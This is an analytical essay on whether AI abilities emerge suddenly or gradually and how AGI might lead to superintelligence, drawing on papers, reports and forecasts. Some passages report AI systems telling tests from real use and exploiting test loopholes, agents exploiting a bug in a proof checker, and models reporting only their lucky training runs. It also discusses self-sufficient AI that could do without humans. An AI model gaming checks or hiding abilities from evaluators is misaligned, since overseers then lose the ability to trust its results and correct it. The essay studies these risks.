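Nobody can count the tasks in a large collection of web text, or say what number corresponds to d. Language models probably passed the threshold for physics problems long ago if those problems vary in a few thousand independent ways, but the threshold may be far off if they vary in billions. Real tasks are also hard to divide into memorized and general ones, as Nguyen and Reddy point out. For example, a student solving a pulley problem may remember half of the solution and derive the rest.

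Training also differs, because the small networks repeat a fixed set of tasks while large language models usually receive new text at each step. Lu and colleagues expect some of their results not to hold when each step uses new data, though they do not name the task threshold as one of them.

Many separate thresholds can also add up to a smooth curve. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, each appearing abruptly at a different point in training. Its average score then rises by 0.1 percentage points with each new skill, and jumps only if many skills appear close together. The robot model that learned from videos of people may have crossed one such threshold as its pretraining broadened, but six noisy measurements are too few to tell.

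### The dispute over emergent abilities

Most evidence of thresholds in large language models comes from a handful of models of different sizes. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and it could not be predicted from the trend among the smaller ones. They listed 137 examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews the argument that followed. One of its examples is three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

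In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most such jumps come from how researchers score answers. Many tests give no credit for an almost correct answer, which distorts the curve as it did in the robot's spice task. The distortion is larger when ten steps must all be correct.

| Accuracy at each step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

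Accuracy per step rises by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while the share of completed tasks rises from one in nine to nine in ten. Earlier gains in accuracy add few completed tasks. A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.7 per step goes from completing 0.1% of its tasks to 3%.

The same arithmetic applies to addition. If every sum had four digits and a model got each digit right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to 32%, 53% and 95% per digit. As the models grow, the gain from each doubling in size rises from about 6 percentage points to about 19 in whole-answer accuracy, but falls from about 19 to about 11 in per-digit accuracy. Digits are not really independent, because of carrying, but the same three models can show what looks like a breakthrough or diminishing returns, depending on the measure.

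Berti and colleagues find this reply less complete than it seems. Schaeffer's team measured arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols in an answer, which can be a poor guide to skill. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and the answer 2,724 has only one wrong digit although it is 7,000 too low. Schaeffer's team also set a very strict test for emergence. They divided the range of scores by the median difference between one model and the next, and counted an ability as emergent only if the result was above 100. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5.

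Some jumps also remain under finer scoring. Du and colleagues (2024) used measures that account for a model's confidence in the right answer, and performance on two broad knowledge tests still improved suddenly once the model's general prediction error fell below a certain level. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies were too small a share of the mix, models learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. This threshold also appeared in a continuous measure, though the finding concerns the storage of facts rather than transfer.

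But Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. However, the models differed in design and training data, so each could have improved suddenly at a different size, and pooling them would have made the improvement look gradual.

A curve of test scores may be the wrong evidence for deciding whether transfer appears suddenly or by degrees. Berti and colleagues favour a stricter standard, which requires researchers to find a simple mechanism inside the network that explains the new ability. Gibson and colleagues found one for their small transformer, where different internal circuits handled memorized and new rules. Most of the 137 abilities on the original list have no such explanation yet.

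### The same training with different luck

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that many of the jumps are real, but that the model size at which they occur depends partly on chance. They trained 200 copies of a small transformer at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the training data.

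At many sizes, the copies split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not. The share of successful copies and their average accuracy both rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could easily have seen a jump too.

Gradual improvement can easily look like a sudden jump. Suppose the chance of success rises evenly over five model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A laboratory that trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes above it. A second laboratory using the same methods might well find this apparent threshold at a different size.

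Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they measured each copy's error on the worst digit of an answer, which changes continuously, so harsh scoring did not cause the split. The results also showed one true threshold, in the number of layers. Models with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

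The researchers then replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with random weights. They trained 80 copies on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups. When questions made up more than 20%, all the copies scored around or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. They had mostly learned to answer in the right format, much like the model that improved in biology after practising on a single problem.

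A grammar experiment comes closer to transfer. Small transformers learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, and a wrong rule, which moves the first auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move". On new sentences like this one, most six-layer models always applied the correct rule, but some always applied the wrong one and scored zero. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, apparently because they had not fully learned either rule.

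Two models with the same design and data can acquire different inductive biases, so that only one of them transfers correctly. Whether a model passes or fails a transfer test, a single training run therefore can't show how reliably the method produces transfer. The largest model in the study had only 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody has trained 200 copies of a frontier model, so we don't know how much luck matters at that scale.

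### DeepMind's case for continuity

Sudden progress in nearly all skills would matter more than sudden progress in one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind does not expect such broad jumps. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities will not make large jumps when compute, data and research effort increase gradually. This assumption does not limit progress per month or year, because those inputs might grow very fast.

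DeepMind's safety plan relies on each model being only somewhat stronger than the last, so that developers can test their safety methods on current models and correct them before the next one. Shah and colleagues can accept surprises as long as they are rare, affect narrow abilities and do not take a model from complete failure to reliable success in one step.

They argue from how large fields advance, with thousands of researchers dividing a problem into many parts. If the parts can replace one another, their contributions add up, and a breakthrough in one changes the total only a little. If every part is necessary, the weakest one limits overall progress. For example, a system that suddenly became superb at planning experiments would still do poor science if it misread its instruments.

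Katja Grace and colleagues at the research project AI Impacts searched the history of technology for cases of extremely rapid progress on things that people were trying hard to improve. According to Shah and colleagues, the search found several jumps that each equalled more than a century of progress at the previous rate on at least one measure. But because finding these cases took an extensive search, Grace concluded in 2020 that the chance of such a jump in AI is fairly low.

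Sudden jumps in technology can be rare and still matter greatly. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, while the best conventional explosives of the time released less than twice as much energy as the same weight of TNT. This jump was possible because there is a physical threshold at which a chain reaction sustains itself. The jump was also narrow, since it made bombs far more powerful without improving the aircraft that carried them. Past technologies cannot show whether general learning has a similar threshold.

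Shah and colleagues also cite Paul Christiano (2018) and Grace (2020), who examined various arguments for expecting a jump in AI and found them weak. Shah and colleagues find the arguments based on threshold effects most convincing. For example, a model's reasoning might at some level become coherent enough to unlock many abilities at once. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, is a precedent because it helps only models above a certain size.

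They reply that such a threshold marks only the point where one method overtakes another. Suppose direct answers score 40% at every model size, while step-by-step answers score 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% as models grow. The higher of the two scores stays at 40% for the first three sizes and then climbs, so its graph has a corner, like the one in the shop problem, but no jump.

This answer works well where both methods improve smoothly. It does not cover the cascade model, in which steady improvement eventually produces explosive growth, or Byrnes's forecast of a new kind of AI. Shah and colleagues accept that a large enough paradigm shift could change the rate of progress, and say they would then have to reconsider their whole approach. Today's language models therefore provide little evidence against Byrnes's forecast.

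For language models, the evidence mostly favours gradual improvement. Shah and colleagues cite one team that predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute. Another team's forecasts for broad benchmarks were off by up to 20 points after a tenfold increase in compute, an error large enough to miss a large, unexpected gain. Jumps from chance to above 90% are very rare. Shah and colleagues found only a few, including GPT-3's result on a set of mathematical word problems. In the two cases they describe, compute had grown by about a factor of ten or more, so models of intermediate size might have shown a steady rise.

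Some researchers do not think smoother scoring settles whether transfer appears suddenly or by degrees. People usually care whether a program runs or a plan succeeds, and partial credit may be a poor measure of that. Researchers also tend to find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, too late to use it as a warning.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are less confident about the course of progress. They think it could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically before 2030. They also describe current abilities as "jagged", because systems can answer expert science questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. The average of such uneven abilities can rise smoothly even while individual abilities improve in sudden jumps.

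Progress could also seem sudden if tests miss an ability while it gradually develops. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed until after release. This could undermine the safety frameworks that twelve companies published or updated in 2025. Many of these commit a company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, which works only if tests detect the ability in time.

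### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how hard it is to tell a sudden jump from rapid but gradual improvement. It consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, so the test depends more on learning in an unfamiliar environment than on recalling facts. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%.

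In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, he reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month.

These scores don't show whether the best models improved steadily or suddenly in between. A steady climb from near 0% to 70% in eight months would have taken them to about 35% in July, whereas a jump would have left them near zero until one release sharply raised the score. Models from two companies reached similar scores by the same month, so a single lucky training run is an unlikely explanation, but both companies could still have crossed a threshold at about the same time.

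Scores start near zero partly because people build such benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, whatever progress those models have made towards solving them. If a game requires a player to explore, infer the goal and plan a route, a model may improve at all three for some time before it wins. Scores on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, followed a similar course over a longer period. François Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later.

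The 30-point jump between Astra's two scores came from the software around the model, since both runs used the same model. Shah and colleagues mention such improvements as a weakness in the evidence for continuity, because most scaling studies keep this software fixed. A better setup could suddenly make a model already in wide use much more capable.

The scores also don't contradict DeepMind's assumption, which concerns progress relative to compute, data and research effort. A gain of seventy points in eight months might be a smooth response to a very large increase in all three. Checking this would require plotting the scores of many models against those inputs, which companies often keep secret.

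Other abilities improved much less evenly over the same year. Models advanced quickly on unpublished physics problems, but Gemini-4 Argon was only slightly better than an older Gemini model at matching sounds to silent videos. These results come from different companies' models, so they do not show how one model's abilities changed together. But if learning the rules of an unfamiliar game had given models a general ability to understand unfamiliar worlds, we would expect physical perception to have improved more and robot models to have stopped failing most of the tasks on RoboDojo-Sim.

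## Would broad transfer lead to superintelligence?

The claim that transfer leads to superintelligence combines two steps, from narrow to general ability and from general to superhuman ability, and the second needs a separate explanation. People transfer skills from one job to another, and no person is superintelligent. A system that learned new domains as easily as a typical adult might well count as AGI, but it could not outperform tens of thousands of experts.

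Part of the explanation is that AI is software. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware and give it a much larger working memory than any person has. Once a company has trained one excellent AI accountant, it can run 10,000 copies the same day if it has enough chips, whereas each human accountant has to be trained separately. AlphaGo has these advantages too, but it can only play Go, no matter how many copies developers run.

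Transfer makes the copies useful for more kinds of work. It could also make one system better than a team. A statistician may have solved half of a biologist's problem without either of them knowing it. A system that has mastered both fields and recognizes the shared structure can apply that partial solution immediately.

### Ten times more effective compute a year

Effective compute is the available computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the computing, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends of the past decade or more. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Together these give

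1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 10 billion in a decade. A company that can run one copy of a model today could then run more copies than there are people.

Investment can hardly keep growing this fast. At 2.5 times a year, it would grow about 9,500-fold in a decade, from $100 billion a year to several times the current output of the world economy. Even without investment growth, the other two factors still multiply to 4.5 a year. Genewein and colleagues use a cautious figure of 4. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten.

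These figures measure compute rather than ability. If each further gain in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, a tenfold increase in compute each year produces only steady progress. But if ability rises in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues think the result could be either, or anything in between.

### Four pathways from AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways, which could all operate at once. They don't rank the pathways by how much each depends on transfer, but their descriptions suggest large differences.

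The most familiar pathway is scaling, which means larger models, more data and more computing power. Broad transfer would help greatly but isn't strictly required, since training data that covers enough domains could in principle replace it. Brute-force search fails on almost all real problems, even chess, so progress depends on learned assumptions that narrow the search. A larger model improves in every domain where those assumptions hold.

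A paradigm shift would replace today's methods with something very different, such as a new kind of network or brain-like hardware. The importance of transfer depends on the invention. A chip that used a hundredth of the energy would be useful with or without transfer, but Byrnes expects a new kind of AI that can work things out in any field, which would have to be good at transfer. Genewein and colleagues consider paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict.

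In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. This can happen in three ways.

- Better designs. An AI writes more efficient training code or designs a faster chip, much as a genetic change can improve an animal's brain.
- Better data. An AI produces proofs, programs or explanations from which its successors learn, as people learn from books.
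- Better cooperation. AI agents specialize, save resources by doing so, and use the savings to support more agents and further specialization.

None of these requires broad transfer at the start, but transfer matters more as the improvement spreads to other fields. A model that trains on a million new proofs will get better at mathematics, but it will get better at medicine only if some of what it learns carries over.

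Self-improvement could also make ability grow faster than exponentially. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, so ability would become infinite after two years. That is physically impossible, so growth would flatten at some limit. If research instead gets harder and each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the first ten doublings take about 16 years. Genewein and colleagues don't know which pattern AI research will follow, and there is no earlier case to base an estimate on.

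The last pathway is a collective of many AGI agents, organized like a company or a market. Broad transfer matters least here, because the members can specialize. Human institutions already do things that none of their members could do alone, and a hospital can employ different people to treat patients and repair the lifts. AI collectives could grow much faster than human ones and exchange far more information. But Genewein and colleagues note that specialization in current AI collectives is often superficial, because the agents are copies of one model with different instructions. Real specialists would need separate training for each role, though transfer would reduce the amount needed.

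### What could slow progress down?

The table lists the seven main frictions that Genewein and colleagues identify. The last column is an inference from the definition of transfer.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | Would broad transfer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good training data | Yes, because each new domain needs fewer examples |
| Cost and natural resources | Money, chips or energy can't keep up | Partly, because training costs less |
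| Limits of the neural approach | Large pretrained networks can't reach AGI, even with additions | Only if weak transfer is the main limit |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Yes, if methods from one field work in another |
| Abstraction barrier | Models trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Only if it includes the ability to form new concepts |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody has fast, reliable tests of general superhuman ability | No |
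| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or companies limit AI development | No |

The growing difficulty of research may be less of an obstacle than it appears. According to an estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite, continued progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. If AI systems could do the research, a company could run 18 times as many within hours by moving computing from other work, or use a little over a year's growth in effective compute to run them. But the additional AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

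The abstraction barrier is the friction most closely related to transfer. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, suggests that models can recombine human concepts but can't discover fundamentally new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on an enormous amount of text containing only pre-Newtonian science. They think it would be very unlikely to reach general relativity, because it would lack both calculus and universal gravitation. This is a harder version of the Einstein test, and neither test has been run at the scale of a modern model. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 weaken the argument but don't refute it, because the systems that made them had learned from centuries of human mathematics.

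Even a system that could invent concepts would have to check them against the world. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. Chemical reactions take time, heavy objects can be moved only so fast, and nobody can simulate the weather precisely for long. If superintelligence required new concepts that had to be tested this way, its progress might depend on the speed of experiments rather than the speed of computing.

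The evaluation problem could be most severe for self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it rewrite a problem into a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents tried to warn the organizers and began a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. A self-improvement process that relied on this checker would have selected agents that were better at cheating. Broad transfer might make this worse, because an agent that had learned to exploit one checker could use what it learned to exploit others.

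Genewein and colleagues think progress would stop exactly at human level only if several of these frictions were absolute barriers. They consider it more likely, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of ASI. They also think the possibility of ASI within the next decade or two is hard to dismiss.

They also question the idea of one decisive step. They suggest that if progress continues to accelerate, the future may be better described as "a series of transformative societal changes" driven by advances in many fields. A software design breakthrough might take weeks to test and a new Alzheimer's treatment many years, even if the same AI proposed both. A transfer milestone could start such a series without determining when the later steps happen.

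### Naming the milestone and the reason

In a 2026 essay, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that "AGI" has become too vague to help predict a sudden change. Serious people have said that AGI already exists, while others put it a decade or more away. She advises naming the specific milestone and explaining why it would bring a phase change, and she gives four examples.

- Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.
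- AI as adaptable as people could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people and could therefore dispense with them.
- AI that was conscious, or deserved moral consideration for another reason, should radically change how people treat it.

Human-like adaptability is the closest of these to broad transfer, but Toner connects it with jobs, not superintelligence. By her standard, "transfer will change everything" is incomplete. A better version would be that a model can learn most unfamiliar jobs from a week of examples, so companies no longer need to build a separate system for each one. This gives a clear milestone and a clear reason, but reaching it would not show that the model can surpass large organizations of experts.

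Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines the self-sufficiency milestone as the point when an AI population could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, power stations and robots as well as its software. At first it might grow by making its code more efficient. Later it would have to mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build buildings and power plants. Eventually it would need new science, because its sources of energy and raw materials would run out.

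Physical transfer would matter much more for a self-sufficient AI population than for proving theorems. After a flood, a robot might have to repair a type of pump it had never seen, with no engineer to record a demonstration. The leading entry on RoboDojo-Sim has a success rate of 36%, which suggests that robot models are still far from this level. Cotra nevertheless thought in early 2026 that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and that it was more likely than not within ten.

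Self-sufficiency and superintelligence could arrive at different times. An ASI might still depend on people to maintain the power grid, and AI systems might be able to run every factory before anyone has put them in charge of one. Cotra accepts that self-sufficiency depends on deployment because she expects companies to automate their own supply chains as soon as they can. She chose the milestone because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself.

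### Learning that continues after training

Another candidate for the decisive step is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience over weeks or years. A new employee who hears in January that a supplier always delivers late will still know it in June. A model whose weights stay fixed after training can't use that information in the next conversation unless someone includes it in the input again.

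Khoja and Hiscott consider continual learning the most uncertain of the remaining gaps. They use a definition of AGI that divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten equally weighted areas. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%, but both scored zero in long-term memory storage. Long inputs can hide this problem for a while, but not over months of work. They think ordinary engineering will probably close the other gaps, but that continual learning needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models.

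Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model would need continual learning to reach that score, because perfect scores in the other nine areas would total only 90%. This requirement comes from their definition, and a definition that gave memory less weight might not require continual learning.

Continual learning and transfer solve different problems. A system might remember everything about one supplier but learn nothing that helped with the next, or it might immediately see the similarity between two suppliers but forget both by the next day. A system with both abilities could build on its experience and share it with copies of itself. If 1,000 copies worked for a year in different companies and shared what they learned, each could start the next year with 1,000 years of experience. How much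 of that experience was useful outside the company where it came from would depend on transfer.

This makes continual learning a better candidate than transfer alone for the step towards superintelligence, because no person can absorb the experience of 1,000 others. But this assumes that developers can combine the lessons without overwriting older ones. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the features that researchers are still trying to add.

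### Adaptability in place of generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject generality as the goal. They argue that people only seem general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, loses to ordinary chess programs. In their view, people are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival and can adapt impressively within that range.

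Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) is a proposed replacement for AGI. An SAI could learn to outperform people at any important task they do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Progress towards SAI is measured by how long the system takes to learn a new task and the range of tasks it can learn.

Hassabis and Elon Musk reject the claim that people aren't general. They say it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little time, memory or data, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Ruthenis's comparison with Turing-completeness has the same weakness, since it also leaves out the time a task takes. But almost all possible problems have no pattern and are of no interest to anyone. A system could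 fail at nearly all of them and still be general in the sense used here.

Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialization has a similar gap. They argue that a system with finite energy does better if it concentrates on a few tasks, because energy spread over an infinite number leaves almost none for each. This treats each task's energy needs as separate, but with transfer, learning one task reduces the energy needed for the next. Specialization has real advantages where transfer is weak or negative, as when SIMA 2 became better at games and worse at mathematics, but experiments are needed to measure how large they are.

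The two measures of SAI come close to measuring transfer. Time to learn a new task resembles the learning-speed version of transfer gain, which compares how many examples two models need, but SAI includes no comparison with a model that starts from scratch. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess within hours with no prior knowledge except the rules. It would score very well on learning time, although it transferred nothing, because it could play millions of games against itself on powerful hardware. A test that counted examples as well as hours, and included an untrained control, would show whether a system learned quickly because of transfer or because of extensive practice on fast hardware.

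Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless expect transfer to play a large part. They favour self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data, and world models that allow planning and zero-shot transfer to new tasks. A system that learned quickly in some other way would also score well on their measure. That is reasonable if the aim is a useful machine, but someone would still have to decide which tasks are important.

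### How much AI research AI already does

AI research is one specialty that might make all the others easier to acquire. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which reports that Claude, the company's AI, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August. The share was less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), which also explains the method.

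1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail.
2. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out each type of task.
3. A separate Claude model rated the automation on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement.

Claude leads a task when it works at AL4, doing most of the work from general instructions while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where people and AI collaborate, and none had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

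Laboratories have no common method for such measurements, and a Claude model may make the same mistakes as the Claude model whose work it rates. *AI正自主制造下一代AI？* (胡, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges both problems. The company plans to let outside evaluators check its figures.

Leading on many tasks is also easier than completing a research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research organization Epoch AI had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each try to invent a new way to improve a language model after pretraining. They had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention, unknown to both models, that lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

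Once the researchers allowed for slower training, Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the lucky ones. If random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the average. Newer models that probably knew the human invention from their training data also failed to match it, so both finding an idea and carrying it out were difficult.

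This was a single problem, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month. A computer can check a proof, but a noisy experiment requires judgement about which results to believe. The *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 likewise notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

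### From faster work to faster progress

A laboratory's progress can speed up much less than its programmers do. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, and the steps have to follow one another, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

By Amdahl's law, the work that AI does not speed up limits how much faster the whole process can become. If the 26% of work that Claude leads also took 26% of the time, and Claude did it instantly, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would be 10 times as fast. In practice, AI also speeds up work that it does not lead, so 1.35 is probably too low. But by June, when Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

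Estimates of the effect on progress differ. In April, Anthropic thought that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, and cites another model that implies about eight. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded in May that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

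If algorithms improved just twice as fast, their yearly improvement factor would rise from 3 to 9 (3²), and effective compute would grow about 34 times a year instead of 11. Complete automation could speed progress up more. The Decoder describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which computing power becomes the only limit on progress.

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that most of the evidence depends on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes better indicators, including how researchers spend their time and how much of a laboratory's research budget goes to capital.

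### Could a specialist in AI research get there first?

A narrow system could lead to superintelligence even if it never transfers what it has learned to other fields, such as physics. For example, a system that is excellent at programming and machine learning but can't predict where a thrown ball will land could design a better learning method. Its developers could then use that method to train a successor on physics, medicine and law. If each successor designed a better method for training the next, one of them might be an ASI after several generations.

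Self-improvement could probably begin without transfer in physics. The engineers who built AlphaGo could not have beaten Lee Sedol, the champion it defeated in 2016, but they knew how to make a program learn. AlphaGo learned first from records of expert human games and then by playing against itself, where the rules of Go determined the winner. An AI system doing research could likewise improve a model's understanding of physics by using tests such as IntPhys 2 to score each attempt, even if the system could not pass those tests itself.

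The usual reply is that such a system would still need transfer to act in other domains. Transfer would be hard to avoid in domains that lack enough data or a reliable score. A model can't practise a peace negotiation a million times, for example, and a researcher who knows nothing about diplomacy can't easily tell whether a successor has become better at it. In domains that have both, direct training could give the final system the competence it would need to count as an ASI.

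The specialist may also need more breadth than the story suggests. AI research involves choosing questions, interpreting noisy results and noticing when a test measures the wrong thing. The models in Epoch AI's experiment were weakest at this kind of work. A system that excelled at it might already have skills useful in many other sciences.

Experiments would also limit its speed. If research ran ten times as fast and everything else kept up, algorithms would improve by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, in a year. But researchers need computers to test their ideas, and the other two growth factors increase the supply of computing power only about 3.75-fold a year. Expanding that supply faster would require more chips and power stations, and so more physical work.

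The specialist's route would become more credible if models that AI had largely built improved at physical tasks as quickly as at programming. A laboratory could check this by giving each new generation the same private tests of programming and physical tasks. It would also have to record how much physical training data each generation received, because more data could raise the physical scores even if the learning method had not improved.

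## Would passing a milestone change the world at once?

An AI that took over a laboratory's research would still have to wait for chips and power stations, and everyone outside the laboratory would need time to put its inventions to use. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that this adoption will take decades. They conclude that if a company announced it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans.

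### The bomb and the electric motor

AI companies often treat AGI as the Manhattan Project treated the atomic bomb. Kapoor and Narayanan think the bomb was a real milestone because the explosion left no doubt that it worked and because its effects were immediate. It helped end the Second World War and changed the balance of power between countries. They expect AGI to have neither property. They see no particular level of ability at which everything changes, so they expect no single event to show that AGI has arrived, and they think its economic effects would depend on how fast people adopted it.

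Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread, and electric motors show why. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but around 1920 American factories still got about half of their mechanical power from electric motors. Many owners had replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big savings came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building.

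AI needs similar changes. Companies have to turn models into products, train their staff and reorganize work, and governments have to write rules. Kapoor and Narayanan add that economic growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year. The growth was extraordinary because it continued for decades.

Strong transfer would shorten one of these delays, the time spent adapting AI to a new field. Kapoor and Narayanan expect developers to do this separately for each field, even if the underlying abilities are general. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to adopt an AI system: three to adapt it to the hospital's patients and records, then seven for trials, approval and staff training. If transfer saves 99% of the adaptation time, the total only falls to about seven years. But hospitals would no longer have to compete for the few engineers who can do the adapting, so thousands could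 start in the same year. The effects would still be slow to arrive, but they might reach many places at about the same time.

Transfer also weakens the essay's argument about jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to move to tasks that AI has not yet taken over, which assumes that people can learn those tasks before AI does. A system that could learn most unfamiliar jobs from a week of examples would often learn the new tasks before people did.

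### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the environment. Unlike capability, which belongs to the AI system, power depends on what people allow the system to do. A model that can write a perfect payment order has no power over a bank account until someone connects it to the account. Kapoor and Narayanan criticize Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for mixing capability and power in his definition of "powerful AI", which includes both proving theorems and ordering materials.

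Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea of a critical point after which humanity can't stay in control, because people choose how much power to give AI. They expect companies to have good business reasons to supervise their AI, and regulators to add more where necessary. They defend this view at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

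The distinction is useful but hard to maintain for some abilities. A system that is very good at breaking into computers, for example, can gain access that nobody gave it. Control also depends on the choices of everyone who runs a capable model, and may depend most on those of the least careful.

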